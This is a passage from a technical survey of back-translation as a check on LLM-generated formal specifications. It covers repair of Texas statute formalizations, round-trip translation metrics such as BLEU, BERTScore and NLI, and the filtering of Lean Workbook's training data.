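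GPT-5.2 attributed the error to the first step in 83% of its traffic diagnoses and 97% of its wildlife diagnoses. Its first formulas may have been that bad, but the instruction to check the first step first may also have led it to stop there. When the researchers tested this by removing the fixed order from the prompt, the first step's share fell to 9% for traffic and 16% for wildlife, while the last step's share rose to 74% and 64%. Such a large swing suggests that the prompt influenced the diagnoses more than the location of the errors did.

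In the last row of the table, Claude did the diagnosing and GPT-5.2 still did the translating. GPT-5.2's agreements rose from 124 to 136 on traffic and from 60 to 72 on wildlife. Claude traced the problem to the first step in a little under half of these cases and to the last step in about 40%. GPT-5.2 could evidently fix many more disagreements when it was given a different diagnosis.

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) locates faults with fixed rules and solver queries instead of a model's judgement. For scheduling and similar constraint problems, it deletes parts of a contradictory specification to find which requirements conflict. It treats suspicions based only on wording as advisory, so they can't trigger a repair on their own.

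### Drift before and after repair

Agreement between the formulas is useful only if they are also faithful to the original rule. The main evidence of faithfulness comes from natural language inference (NLI), in which a trained classifier estimates whether one text entails or contradicts another. Amrollahi and colleagues used it to compare each original rule with its back-translation, and counted a rule as drifting if the classifier labelled the pair contradictory or unrelated. The classifier did not influence the repairs. It makes mistakes, especially when two texts express the same duty in different words, so these counts are rough.

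Adding up the results for both models and both statutes gives:

| | Drifting, formulas agree | Drifting, formulas disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 39 of 258 (15.1%) | 47 of 195 (24.1%) |
| After diagnosed repair | 57 of 378 (15.1%) | 23 of 75 (30.7%) |

The disagreeing rules drifted more often than the agreeing rules in all four combinations of model and statute, both before and after repair. After repair, they drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as often.

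The check is a weak filter, though. If the drift labels were correct, rejecting every rule with a disagreement before repair would have caught 47 of the 86 drifting rules, or 55%, but also rejected 40% of the others. After repair, the check would have caught only 29% of the drifting rules and rejected 14% of the others.

The number of drifting rules fell only from 86 to 80, while the number of agreements rose by 120. Random repair ended with 89 drifting rules and regeneration with 87. The methods therefore produced very different amounts of agreement, but the number of back-translations that matched their rules was similar for all of them.

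Even the modest link between agreement and drift overstates how well the check finds bad formulas. The classifier is not given the formulas, so it may report drift when the first formula is right but the back-translation is garbled. The garbled text may also make the second formula wrong. Drift and disagreement would then be linked even if every first formula were correct.

The drift count also leaves out errors like the one in the signal example, where the new rule is stricter than the old one but doesn't contradict it and isn't unrelated to it. The classifier labels changes in strictness "strengthened" or "weakened" instead. After diagnosed repair, nearly a third of the agreeing rules had one of these labels. Many of those formulas are probably fine, since Amrollahi and colleagues attribute the frequent "strengthened" labels among agreeing rules to wordy back-translations of correct formulas,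 but a formula with a dropped condition could easily be among them.

### Twenty-five rules read blind

In a small human study that checked the formulas directly, an author trained in formal methods read 25 rules from Claude's runs alongside their first formulas, without knowing whether Z3 had found agreement. Of the 14 agreeing rules, 13 had faithful formulas and one had a minor fault, such as a wrong bound or scope. Of the 11 disagreeing rules, eight had faithful formulas and three had minor faults. The annotator judged none of the 25 formulas seriously wrong.

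The difference is in the expected direction, but chance could easily produce it. If the four faulty formulas had been scattered at random among the 25 rules, at least three would have landed in the disagreeing group about 21% of the time. One fault among the 14 rules in the agreeing group is compatible with a true rate as high as a third. The sample contained no seriously unfaithful formula, so it can't show whether the check would catch one. Amrollahi and colleagues describe the study as giving a direction rather than a rate.

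If eight in 11 disagreeing rules had faithful formulas, most of the disagreements in this sample were false alarms, caused by errors in the English translation or the second formula. A user who discarded every disagreeing formula would throw away mostly good ones, which is the best argument for having a repair stage.

The annotator also marked where each of the 11 disagreeing rules had first lost its meaning, without seeing Claude's diagnosis. The annotator's answer matched Claude's for seven rules. The accuracy of Claude's diagnoses is very uncertain with so few rules, but the result suggests that wrong ones are common.

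### Repairs that leave the formula alone

A user would keep the first formula, and only a repair to the first step can change it. Claude attributed the disagreement to the last step in 55% of its traffic diagnoses and 60% of its wildlife diagnoses, and to the back-translation in another 21% and 8%. So roughly seven in ten of its diagnoses led to repairs that could turn a disagreement into an agreement without changing the first formula.

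That is reasonable when the first formula was right and errors in the later steps caused the disagreement. But the same repairs also produce agreement when the first formula is wrong. If a system could repair the last two steps perfectly, every rule would end in agreement, whatever its first formula required.

The paper's own worked example shows how this can happen. The rule forbids drivers to cross an unprotected fire hose on a street unless the fire official in command consents. Claude's first formula, in simplified notation, was roughly:

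hose(r, t) ∧ ¬consent(v, t) → ¬on_roadway(v, r, t)

Under the formula, if there is a hose on roadway r and vehicle v has no consent, v must not be on that roadway. Taken literally, this applies even to a car parked at the far end of the street from the hose. The back-translation nevertheless described a ban on driving over the hose, which is much closer to the rule than to the formula. It also left out "unprotected".

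The second formula required the vehicle to be stopped instead of off the roadway, and Z3 found the difference. Claude traced the error to the last step and said the formula should have used `(not (on_roadway v r t))`. The repaired formula used this condition, and the two formulas then agreed. Amrollahi and colleagues present this as a success, and call the first formula plausible and the back-translation faithful.

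The second formula was wrong, since stopping on top of a hose doesn't satisfy the rule. But a ban on being anywhere on the road isn't a natural reading of a ban on driving over a hose. The diagnosing model was given the first formula, and the correction it recommended was that formula's conclusion. The instruction to discuss only the texts around the faulty step doesn't prevent this, because the model was given the others too. Once the repair call receives the correction, the second formula is no longer an independent attempt to formalize the English.

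Repair can even remove the evidence of a mistake. Suppose the first formula omits the audible signal, but the back-translator adds it to the English because it is part of the usual traffic rule. The second formula will then include the signal, and Z3 will report a difference. The error is in the first formula, but if the diagnosis wrongly attributes the difference to a condition added in the English, the repair will delete the signal there and both formulas will encode the same wrong rule.

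Of the 120 rules that reached agreement through diagnosed repair, 18 (15%) were drifting at the end. Rules that agreed from the start drifted at the same rate, which is some reassurance about the repaired rules as a group. But among all 195 rules that initially disagreed, the number drifting fell only from 47 to 41. Repair therefore seems to have brought rules that weren't drifting into agreement more often than it corrected those that were. A repair to the last step can't affect drift, because it changes neither the rule nor the back-translation.

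### Exceptions, missing words and circular repairs

Four kinds of failure recur in the traffic results. The first occurs in rules that pass the check because their two formalizations agree. Amrollahi and colleagues inspected a handful of these rules that the classifier had labelled as drifting, and found that most had really changed meaning. Usually a negation or an exception had been inverted, as in the passing rule, where "these duties do not apply" came back as a statement of the duties.

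The other three explain why 22 of Claude's traffic rules still disagreed after three rounds of repair. In about 14 of them, the schema lacked a predicate the rule needed. For example, one rule refers to the ends of a safety zone, but the schema could express only distance from something in general. Others have exceptions, such as stopping briefly to pick up a passenger. The diagnosis correctly identified the missing distinction, but no repair could express it.

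Gaps in the schema may cause more trouble when the formulas agree. One rule requires a driver coming out of an alley or driveway to yield to approaching vehicles. Its back-translation required the driver to keep "an assured clear distance" from other vehicles on the road. The human inspector accepted this as equivalent and blamed the classifier for reporting a contradiction. But in Texas's rule on following distance, that phrase means enough room to stop without hitting the vehicle ahead. A driver who pulls out in front of a fast car may have plenty of room ahead and still force the other driver to brake. If the formula meant the same as its back-translation, the wrong duty passed both the solver's check and the inspector's.

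In about five of the 22 rules, the fault moved from step to step. These rules had several clauses, and repairing the first formula would expose or create a problem in the English. Repairing the English then caused a problem in the second formula. In about three rules, the diagnosed step was the same every time, and each repair brought back a variant of the same error. Some rules failed in more than one way. Extra rounds would probably not have helped most of the 22, because someone first had to add the missing predicates to the schema.

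## Scoring back-translated prose against the original

Back-translation can serve as an automatic check only if a program can detect when the English no longer matches the requirement. The classifier that looked for drift in the Texas statutes is one way to do this. Machine translation researchers have debated other methods for decades, because people want to know whether a translation is good even when they can't read the language it's in.

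### A perfect trip through bad Portuguese

Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, tested the popular practice of judging a free online translator by translating a text into another language and back. In one example, "tit for tat" became "melharuco para o tat", which means nothing in Portuguese, and then came back as "tit for tat".

He put four texts of about 100 sentences each through five systems. He scored every forward translation against a human translation and every returned text against the original, mainly with BLEU, a measure of shared words and phrases. The correlation between the two sets of scores was −0.04, whereas it would be positive if round trips were informative. In a second experiment, with one system and six texts of varying difficulty, the correlation was −0.31.

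Somers concluded that round-trip translation is good for "absolutely nothing". One of his measures, an F-score that counts matching words, gave correlations of 0.61 and 0.59, which he considered far too weak to use. They do suggest some relationship, although the 20 scores behind the 0.61 came from only four texts.

He blamed word-for-word translation. A system that can't analyse a sentence replaces each word separately, and translating back the same way restores much of the original vocabulary. One returned sentence began "Everyone of which here delighted become us that the courts" but still scored 0.59 out of 1.

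### A partial rehabilitation

Moon, Cho and Park (2020), in *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation*, argued that the fault was in BLEU. A system in their data translated "We know it won't change students' behaviour instantly" into German and back as "We know that it will not change student behavior immediately". By BLEU score, the result ranked 1,947th of 1,997, although it means the same as the original. They replaced BLEU with scores based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to words or sentences so that similar meanings get similar numbers.

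They compared the scores with human ratings from a 2019 translation competition. These are their average correlations for BLEU and for BERTScore, which matches words by their embeddings:

| What the score had to rank | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Systems translating into English | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Systems translating from English | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| Single sentences into English | 0.05 | 0.12 |
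| Single sentences from English | 0.09 | 0.27 |

The sentence rows use a different statistic, which measures how often the score ranks two translations in the same order as people did. A value of 0.12 means the score agreed with people about 56% of the time, and 0.27 means about 63%. The sentence rows are more relevant here because someone checking a specification has one text to accept or reject.

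*Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation* (Zhuo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) traced the old negative results to copying. Older statistical systems left unknown words untranslated, so an English word could remain in a German sentence, which is a mistake, and then return to English intact. Zhuo and colleagues built such systems for six language directions. The correlation between forward and round-trip BLEU was between −0.90 and −1.00 when the systems copied unknown words, and between 0.99 and 1.00 when they dropped them.

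Those figures look too good, although the change of sign is still persuasive. The corresponding rank correlations without copying ranged from 0.20 to 1.00, and a correlation of 1.00 alongside a rank correlation of 0.20 suggests that one or two extreme scores produced the result.

A back-translator can also copy names from a formal specification without checking their definitions. Suppose a postcondition is `Sorted(r)`, but the definition of `Sorted` mistakenly accepts every list. A back-translator that relies on the name will write "returns a sorted list", which will score well in any comparison with "sort the list".

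Zhuo and colleagues found that, for modern neural systems, the starting language affects how well round-trip translation predicts translation quality. To predict how well a system translates from English to German, one can translate English text to German and back, or German text to English and back. Across ten language directions, the average correlation between round-trip scores and translation quality was 0.58 when the text started in the source language and 0.86 when it started in the target language. A check that starts from the requirement corresponds to starting in the source language, which predicted quality less well.

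They also compared round trips with a model trained to rate a translation against its source, machine translation's equivalent of a direct judge. On single sentences, the combined round-trip scores correlated with human ratings at 0.22 for Chinese to English and 0.44 for English to German. The trained model's ratings correlated at 0.47 and 0.64, and adding the round-trip scores raised these only to 0.48 and 0.67.

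### Two translators, one score

A round-trip score depends on both translators, and their effects can't be separated from the score alone. Suppose 80 of 100 specifications are faithful. The back-translator garbles 16 of those 80, and for 6 of the 20 unfaithful ones it writes what the author intended rather than what the specification says. Even a perfect comparison with the original would then flag 16 faithful specifications along with 14 unfaithful ones, and pass the other 6 unfaithful ones.

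Moon and colleagues noticed that a back-translator can hide omissions in the forward translation by filling them in. A forward translation might shorten "Kim Jong Un" to "Kim", and a back-translator trained on the same news would restore the full name. They tried eight back-translators on the same English–German systems and described the embedding scores as robust to the choice of back-translator. That holds for the better ones, but BERTScore's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.96 with the best to 0.79 with the weakest.

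These errors do less harm to a ranking of systems than to the score of a single specification. If one back-translator garbles every system's output at about the same rate, all the averages fall together and the ranking stays the same. A single specification's score isn't averaged with others, so one error can distort it. This probably explains much of the gap between the system and sentence rows in the table.

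Zhuo and colleagues had some success with combining back-translators. They planted word-copying systems in a mock competition and scored each competitor's output using all the competitors' back-translators, not just its own. The copying systems could be identified from the average scores in every test.

### Four ways to compare two sentences

The choice of comparison matters as much as the choice of translator. Here are three back-translations that change the requirement's meaning and one that doesn't:

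| Requirement | Back-translation | BLEU | Word-count cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list of user IDs is in strictly increasing order | The list of user IDs is in increasing order | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| The method must not delete the file when the backup fails | The method must delete the file when the backup fails | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| There is a server that handles every request | For every request there is a server that handles it | 0.58 | 0.89 |
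| The list of user IDs is in strictly increasing order | Each user ID is smaller than the next one in the list | 0 | 0.51 |

**Word overlap.** For each n from 1 to 4, BLEU finds pₙ, the share of n-word runs in the new text that also occur in the original. It multiplies their geometric mean by a penalty for texts that are too short:

BLEU = min(1, e^(1 − r/c)) · (p₁p₂p₃p₄)^(1/4)

where r is the length of the original and c the length of the new text. In the first row, the shares are 9/9, 7/8, 5/7 and 4/6. Their geometric mean is 0.80, and the penalty for being one word short brings the score to 0.72. The faithful paraphrase in the last row shares no run of three words with its requirement, so it scores 0. No threshold could accept it and reject the other three.

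**Cosine similarity.** An embedding turns each sentence into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

cos(x, y) = x · y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Vectors that point in the same direction score 1. The table uses word counts as vectors because, though crude, they are easy to check by hand. A learned embedding should place "smaller than the next one" much nearer to "strictly increasing" than word counts do. But it must also place the three wrong sentences further from the right one, even though each shares its topic and nearly all its words.

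Moon and colleagues tested BERTScore and BLEU on pairs of sentences that share most of their words, such as a pair in which a tower and a street had swapped places. They measured how well each metric ranked true paraphrases above the other pairs, where 1 is a perfect ranking. On sentences from Wikipedia, BERTScore scored 0.72 and BLEU 0.64. On questions from Quora, BERTScore scored 0.51 and BLEU 0.35. BERTScore's embeddings helped, but not enough to rely on it to detect a changed quantifier.

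Cosine similarity is also symmetric, so it can't distinguish a specification that is too weak from one that is too strong. The pair "strictly increasing" and "increasing" gets the same score whichever one the author asked for.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* uses a natural language inference (NLI) classifier to test whether two texts entail each other. It counts them as equivalent only if both entailment estimates are at least 0.7 and both contradiction estimates are below 0.2.

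Of the three wrong sentences, an ideal classifier would find the first and third weaker than their requirements and the second contradictory to its requirement.

Real classifiers learn from everyday sentences, and some readers take "increasing" to mean "strictly increasing". A classifier that has learned this usage will label the first pair equivalent. Strict entailment also can't distinguish between true theorems, because they all follow from the axioms and so any two entail each other. A classifier for mathematics would have to learn a narrower relation, which its training data may not contain.

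A current language model asked to compare the two texts would very probably catch all three changes in sentences this short. A single missing condition in a long contract is harder to catch. When GPT-4 compared docstrings in Clover, it noticed contradictions but often overlooked omissions, so it would be more likely to catch the lost "not" than the lost "strictly".

Sometimes the model correctly judges that the two texts match, but the specification is still wrong. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* gives an example of inserting an element into a Java list. If the index is valid, the element at that index afterwards must be the inserted one. One candidate assertion crashes when the inserted element is null, Java's marker for "no object", because of how it tests equality. The back-translation says that the element at that index "equals the inserted element", which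 is a fair description in English, and the judge gave it a perfect 1.0. A better judge would not have found the error, because the back-translation doesn't mention the crash.

### Labels from edited theorems

Testing any of these scores requires specifications already labelled as faithful or unfaithful. In *FormalAlign*, Lu, Wan and colleagues (2024) took English problems paired with correct theorem statements in Lean, a proof assistant, and used those statements as the faithful examples. A program then made 21 unfaithful versions of each statement by changing a constant, an exponent, an equals sign or a variable's type, adding a variable, or substituting a statement from another problem.

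FormalAlign doesn't translate back. It scores the English directly against the Lean, by averaging two numbers. The first reflects how probable a fine-tuned model finds the Lean text after reading the English, and the second is the cosine similarity of the model's internal vectors for the two. The main test was to pick the faithful statement out of 22, where guessing would succeed 4.5% of the time:

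| Score used | FormL4-Basic | MiniF2F-Valid |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity only | 45.25% | 20.49% |
| Probability only | 98.98% | 53.69% |
| Both | 99.21% | 66.39% |
| GPT-4 as a direct judge | 88.91% | 64.34% |

FormL4-Basic resembles the training data, and MiniF2F contains competition problems. Cosine similarity alone performed poorly on both, even though the model was trained to make the compared vectors match. On MiniF2F, combining it with the probability score did 13 points better than the probability score alone.

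The labels are doubtful. In the paper's example, a cone has base area b = 30 and height h = 13/2, and the theorem states that its volume v is 65. One version labelled unfaithful adds a real variable x that appears nowhere else. This leaves the meaning unchanged, so a judge that correctly accepts the version is marked wrong. Another makes b a rational number instead of a real one, which hardly matters when b is 30.

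When Lean experts labelled 80 of the MiniF2F items, they agreed with the official labels only 79.58% of the time on average. The disagreements may reflect mistakes by the experts as well as errors in the labels. FormalAlign matched 65% of the labels and GPT-4o matched 47.5%. GPT-4o's score is odd because accepting every item in this balanced sample would have scored about 50%, and Lu and colleagues had searched for GPT-4o's best threshold.

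### Noticing the edit instead of the error

Amster and colleagues describe a further problem with editing. If the edited items are exactly the unfaithful ones, a judge can score well by noticing edits, without considering what the requirement means.

The cone shows how easy this can be. Changing b to 31 makes the volume about 67.2, and squaring b makes it 1,950, so the theorem is false in both cases. Anyone who does the arithmetic can reject both versions without seeing the English problem. But a translator's own mistakes may not be detectable this way. A theorem about the wrong cone can be consistent, and so can a sorting specification that doesn't require the output to keep the input's items.

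A round-trip score can benefit in the same way. A back-translator is likely to describe an unedited statement in ordinary mathematical English, close to the wording of the requirement, and an edited one in clumsier English. The score then falls because the English is awkward, whether or not the statement's meaning has changed. Amster and colleagues therefore add statements that are rewritten without changing their meaning and still labelled "faithful".

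### Labels from people

ProofNetVerif contains 3,752 pairs, each with a reference formalization of a mathematical statement and a candidate formalization. People labelled each candidate as faithful or unfaithful to the informal statement. Nobody edited the candidates to be wrong, so the dataset avoids the problem of artificial errors.

*Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024), which introduced the set, used it to test BEq+, a method that tries to prove the candidate and the reference equivalent. BEq+ recognised only 48.3% of the faithful candidates, and a simpler version recognised 30.9%. Both did worse on long statements. Like FormalAlign's results, these figures don't measure the similarity of two English texts, but they show why people want such a measure. A proof-based check can reject about half of the faithful candidates even when it has a trusted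 reference to compare them with.

Human labels have errors too. *SemantEq* (2026) reviewed the test pairs labelled equivalent and changed 102 labels, all to "not equivalent". Of those 102 pairs, 88 were reviewed because the paper's own evaluation tool had rejected them. A person made every final decision, and the paper reports results with both the original and the revised labels. But a review that looks for mistakes where the tool disagrees with the labels, and only among pairs labelled equivalent, will tend to move the labels towards the tool's verdicts.

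The two sets of labels also measure different things. The original labellers compared a candidate with the English, while *SemantEq* compares it with the reference. If the English allows two readings, a candidate can be faithful to it without being equivalent to the reference.

*Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (2026) reports another audit of the pairs labelled equivalent, in which the evaluators' outputs did not determine the labels. The criterion is whether one natural-language statement could faithfully describe both formal statements. This is close to what a back-translation check assumes, and it has the same weakness, which is that the auditor has to decide whether an ambiguous sentence is a faithful description.

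### A perfect match that misleads

All of these labels measure agreement with a text or a reference, not with what the writer meant. Suppose someone wrote "every request is handled by a server" and meant that one server handles everything. The several-servers formula could still be translated back into the same words, and all four comparators should then give it full marks.

A more careful back-translator might write "every request is handled by a server, possibly a different one each time". This sentence is the most likely to alert the author to the ambiguity, but its BLEU score is 0.47, well below the 0.72 for the sentence that lost "strictly". A classifier or a model might also mark it down because it is more specific than the requirement. A developer who tunes a back-translator for high similarity will therefore train it to preserve ambiguities instead of pointing them out.

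When two likely candidates disagree, the Java assertion tool instead finds a concrete case that separates them, such as inserting null, and asks the programmer whether the intended assertion should hold there. In the experiments, a program that already had the correct assertion answered in the programmer's place, so the results don't show how often people would answer correctly.

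## Lean Workbook: back-translation as a filter for training data

Comparing a specification's back-translation with the original English can help sort thousands of specifications, even when the comparison is too unreliable to approve any one of them. Training models to formalize mathematics requires large collections of paired English and formal text, and a collection can be useful even if some pairs are wrong. Researchers first used back-translation to write the English half of each pair, and later to decide which pairs to keep.

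### The easier direction

In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested OpenAI's Codex on translation between English and Isabelle, a proof assistant. Codex formalized 38 of 150 competition problems (25.3%) perfectly. For the reverse direction, an Isabelle expert picked 38 formal statements, mostly from more advanced mathematics, and Codex translated 29 of them (76%) into English "more-or-less" correctly.

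These percentages come from different material, and the standard for the English was looser. Wu and colleagues forgave mistakes that a reader would correct from context. In one case, two points had to be in the same connected part of the plane after a curve was removed. The English left out the removal, which made the condition trivial. A mathematician would correct this while reading, but someone checking a specification would either raise a false alarm or learn to ignore missing conditions.

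Jiang, Li and Jamnik (2023), in *Multilingual Mathematical Autoformalization*, cite a fairer comparison by Azerbayev and colleagues, who tested Codex in both directions on 371 university-level problems. Codex translated 62.3% correctly into English and 13.4% correctly into formal language. Jiang and colleagues attribute the gap to conditions that a translator can leave out of English but must supply in formal language. For example, "Two roots of the equation x² − 3x + 2 = 0, x₁ and x₂, sum up to 3" is acceptable English, but an Isabelle version must add x₁ ≠ x₂, because otherwise both could be 1.

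Translating formal statements into English is easier than the reverse, so GPT-4 was used to translate about 332,000 statements from two large formal libraries. The resulting pairs became a training dataset called MMA. Machine translation researchers also call this back-translation, although it doesn't check anything. People had written the formal half of every pair, so GPT-4's mistakes affected only the English. For instance, GPT-4 took the type `eint` to mean the integers with both infinities added, but the library adds only positive infinity. An open model that had produced nothing usable before training on MMA then wrote formal statements that needed little or no correction for 16 to 18% of test problems. *Lean-ing on Quality* (2025) continued this approach and favoured better data over data in more formal languages.

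### From a forum post to a Lean theorem

MMA's English describes library lemmas, which are not much like the problems people set each other. *Lean Workbook* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead started from English that people had written in posts on a mathematics contest forum. The mistakes were then in the formal half of each pair rather than the English half, so the pairs needed filtering.

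One of their problems asks for a proof that the cube of any integer is congruent to 0, 1 or −1 modulo 9. A model fine-tuned to translate in both directions turns it into a Lean theorem equivalent to this one:

```
theorem cube_mod_nine (n : ℤ) :
  n^3 ≡ 0 [ZMOD 9] ∨ n^3 ≡ 1 [ZMOD 9] ∨ n^3 ≡ -1 [ZMOD 9] := by sorry
```

The word `sorry` stands in for a proof, so Lean checks only that the statement is well formed. If the statement compiles, the same model translates it back into English. Another model, Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, then compares the two English problems and answers "same" or "different". It is prompted to treat the problems as different if any statement in them differs. Ying and colleagues call this the NLI test, although the judge is a general chat model, not a classifier. For problems that ask for an answer, Ying and colleagues add "Show that it is" and the answer, because a Lean theorem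 needs a statement to prove.

These are the numbers of problems left after each stage:

| Stage | Problems |
|---|---|
| Extracted from the forum | 1,088,678 |
| Judged well defined by Qwen | 458,692 |
| On suitable topics | 327,870 |
| Lean statement compiles | 205,079 |
| Back-translation judged the same | 57,231 |

The last two rows come from the sixth and final round. After each round, three experts, all prize winners in a national mathematics olympiad, looked for patterns in the statements that had failed to compile or whose back-translation differed from the original problem. They corrected some by hand, added them to the training data and retrained the translator. Over six rounds they added 341 problems. In the last round, nearly 148,000 statements compiled but failed the back-translation test, so the experts saw only a tiny fraction of the failures.

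In the early rounds, Ying and colleagues assumed that statements that passed were correct, so an expert would not have seen an error that back-translation hid. Later they sampled problems by topic, including ones that had passed, and stopped when nearly 95% of the sampled statements that had passed were correct.

### How good are the 57,231?

The reported accuracy is 93.5%, which would leave about 3,700 wrong statements. It is a weighted average over 16 topic tags, based on ten sampled problems for each of the three most common tags and five for each of the others. Of these 95 problems, 85 were correct. The three most common tags carry 88% of the weight, so the average depends mostly on their 30 problems, 28 of which were correct. With a sample that small, the true accuracy for those tags could be as low as 78%.

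Ying and colleagues also report that the retrained model still handled integer division and problems about maxima and minima correctly only about half the time. It would write the cube root of abc as `(a*b*c)^(1/3)`, where Lean treats 1/3 as whole-number division and rounds it down to 0, so the expression always equals 1. The obvious back-translation is still "the cube root of abc", which would pass the filter. For "the maximum of a is 10", the model might write only a ≤ 10, without requiring that a can reach 10.

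Even the examples printed in the paper contain mistakes. Ying and colleagues ran the pipeline on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, with 100 translations of each. For 23 problems at least one translation passed, and people kept 21. A printed example concerns a society whose 1,978 members are numbered from 1 and come from six countries. The task is to prove that some member's number is the sum of two numbers belonging to members from the same country. Lean's type for the members counts from 0, so the member at position i has number i + 1, and the condition should be

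i + k + 1 = j

The printed theorem has i + k = j + 1. With i = 1 and j = k, this becomes 1 + k = k + 1, so any member from the same country as the member at position 1 satisfies it. Either formula could naturally be described as "one member's number is the sum of two others". Another printed example omits "positive" from a problem about positive integers, so it allows 0.

A higher pass count doesn't mean better translations, either. After Ying and colleagues trained the final model further on the filtered data, 82,893 of its statements passed, and the share of compiled statements that passed rose from 28% to 36%. They released these statements as Lean Workbook Plus, but people who examined them found more mistakes in number theory, especially with primes, maxima and minima. This is possibly because the same model translates in both directions, so training can make its two translations agree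 better without making either more accurate. *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning* (Shebzukhov, 2026) later used such agreement directly as a training signal.

### A hundred candidates through a filter

As with any check, the worth of a pass depends on how many candidates were faithful to begin with. The table below follows 100 candidate statements through some invented filters, and also counts the faithful ones that survive:

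| Faithful candidates | Faithful ones that pass | Unfaithful ones that pass | Kept: faithful + unfaithful | Share of kept that is faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90% | 10% | 72 + 2 | 97% |
| 50 | 90% | 10% | 45 + 5 | 90% |
| 20 | 90% | 10% | 18 + 8 | 69% |
| 20 | 90% | 30% | 18 + 24 | 43% |
| 20 | 45% | 10% | 9 + 8 | 53% |

The rates of 90% and 10% are close to what claimcheck, a recent check by Amster and colleagues, achieved on planted faults. It accepted about 87% of faithful Lean theorem statements and 12% of unfaithful ones. In the first three rows, the filter stays the same while the translator gets worse, so a weak translator needs a much stricter filter than a good one to produce equally clean data.

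The last row shows a different drawback, because the filter discards 11 of the 20 faithful statements. This loss is worse if it falls mainly on hard problems, whose longer statements give the back-translator more chances to make mistakes. Suppose 60 of the 100 candidates are for easy problems, 40 of them faithful, and the other 40 are for hard problems, 20 of them faithful. For easy problems, the filter passes 90% of the faithful statements and 10% of the others. For hard problems, it passes 40% of the faithful statements and 20% of the others. It therefore keeps 36 faithful and 2 unfaithful statements for easy problems, and 8 faithful and 4 unfaithful ones for hard problems.

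A manual check of the kept set would find 88% accuracy. But the filter has reduced hard problems from a third of the faithful statements to less than a fifth. A model trained on this set would get few hard examples, and a third of them would be wrong.

Lean Workbook's published figures don't show how many faithful translations the filter rejected. If 28% of the compiled statements passed and 93.5% of those were faithful, then about 26% of all compiled statements were both faithful and kept. The filter therefore kept 87% of the faithful statements if 30% were faithful to start with, but only 43% if 60% were, in which case it rejected about 70,000 faithful translations. Checking a few hundred rejected statements by hand would have distinguished these cases. *CriticLean* (2025) reports that the difficulty of Lean Workbook's problems clusters around one level, while its own collection has many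 problems at several levels. A filter that loses hard problems would produce this clustering, but the difference could also come from the collections' different sources.

### Choosing among ten translations

A pipeline that makes only one translation per problem loses the problem whenever that translation fails. In *Autoformalizing Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) generated ten translations per problem and chose the best. They found that at least one of the ten was correct 19.5 to 26.5 percentage points more often than a single attempt was.

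Their method gives each candidate two scores. Automated provers test which candidates are equivalent, and the first score is the size of the candidate's equivalent group. A model then translates the candidate back into English, and the second score is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the translation and the original problem.

For the problem "Find the product of 0.666… and 6. The answer is 4.", two of four GPT-4 translations used 2/3 for the recurring decimal, one used 0.66 and one used 0.6666. The two versions with 2/3 are correct and equivalent to each other. The other two give products of 3.96 and 3.9996, so neither is equivalent to any other version. Grouping works here because only the correct translations agree with each other.

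To compare statements with different variable names, the method replaces a numerical claim with a new variable α, defined as the left side minus the right. The correct statement reduces to α = 0, but so does "4 = 4", which a model might write if it solved the problem instead of translating it. The provers therefore treat the two as equivalent. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* raises the same objection to logical equivalence in general, which can match mathematically unrelated statements. Back-translation helps because "4 equals 4" does not resemble the original problem.

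Li and colleagues tested the method on 400 problems from MATH, a set of school competition problems, and on the 488 problems of miniF2F. These are the shares of problems for which the chosen translation by GPT-4 was correct:

| How the method chooses | MATH | miniF2F |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 ranks its own candidates | 37.5% | 32.9% |
| Similarity of the back-translation | 39.5% | 34.9% |
| Largest equivalent group | 42.0% | 41.1% |
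| Both scores | 45.3% | 43.6% |

Back-translation alone adds two points to GPT-4's own ranking. Grouping adds more, and back-translation then adds 3.3 points on MATH and 2.5 on miniF2F. The MATH results are more convincing because people checked the translations. On miniF2F, a program accepted a translation if it could prove the translation equivalent to a reference. If the provers often fail on problems written a certain way, those translations will end up in small groups and also fail the grading, which biases the results in favour of grouping.

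Using both scores helped least on the hardest problems. It raised the success rate from 24.3% to 27.0% on MATH's highest difficulty level, compared with 26.3% to 40.6% one level down.

### When most candidates make the same mistake

Grouping fails when a mistake is more popular than the right answer. Consider the problem "Two whole numbers add up to 6. Find their largest possible product. The answer is 9." Suppose six of ten translations contain only the upper bound:

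x + y = 6 → xy ≤ 9

Three others also require that some pair reaches 9, and the tenth is wrong in another way. The provers correctly find that the six that state only the bound are equivalent, so the method prefers them. But the bound would still be true with 10 in place of 9, so proving it doesn't show that 9 is the maximum. Lean Workbook's translator made this mistake in about half of its maximum and minimum problems, so it is quite possible for a majority of translations to share it.

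Back-translation is unlikely to overturn the majority. Li and colleagues average the logarithms of the two normalised scores, which ranks candidates by

group size × similarity

A correct translation in the group of three therefore needs twice the similarity of a wrong one in the group of six. "Show that the product is at most 9" and "show that the largest product is 9" are too alike for their similarity scores to differ that much, and embeddings often miss such small differences. If all the similarities lie between 0.8 and 1, back-translation can never make a smaller group beat a larger one among ten candidates, because even a group of four would need more than 1.25 times the similarity of a group of five.

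Back-translation can still choose within a group or break a tie. Ties are probably common, since the provers found only about 2.3 equivalences per problem. In one case, the provers failed to match two statements that differed only in the spaces around a 4, which changed how Isabelle inferred the number's type.

Li and colleagues expect the English to reveal most errors, because translating into English is the easier direction. They point out that Isabelle has two operators for powers, `^` and `powr`, and both are translated as "power". This makes the translation easy, but someone reading the English can't tell when the model chose the wrong operator.

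### What later pipelines use

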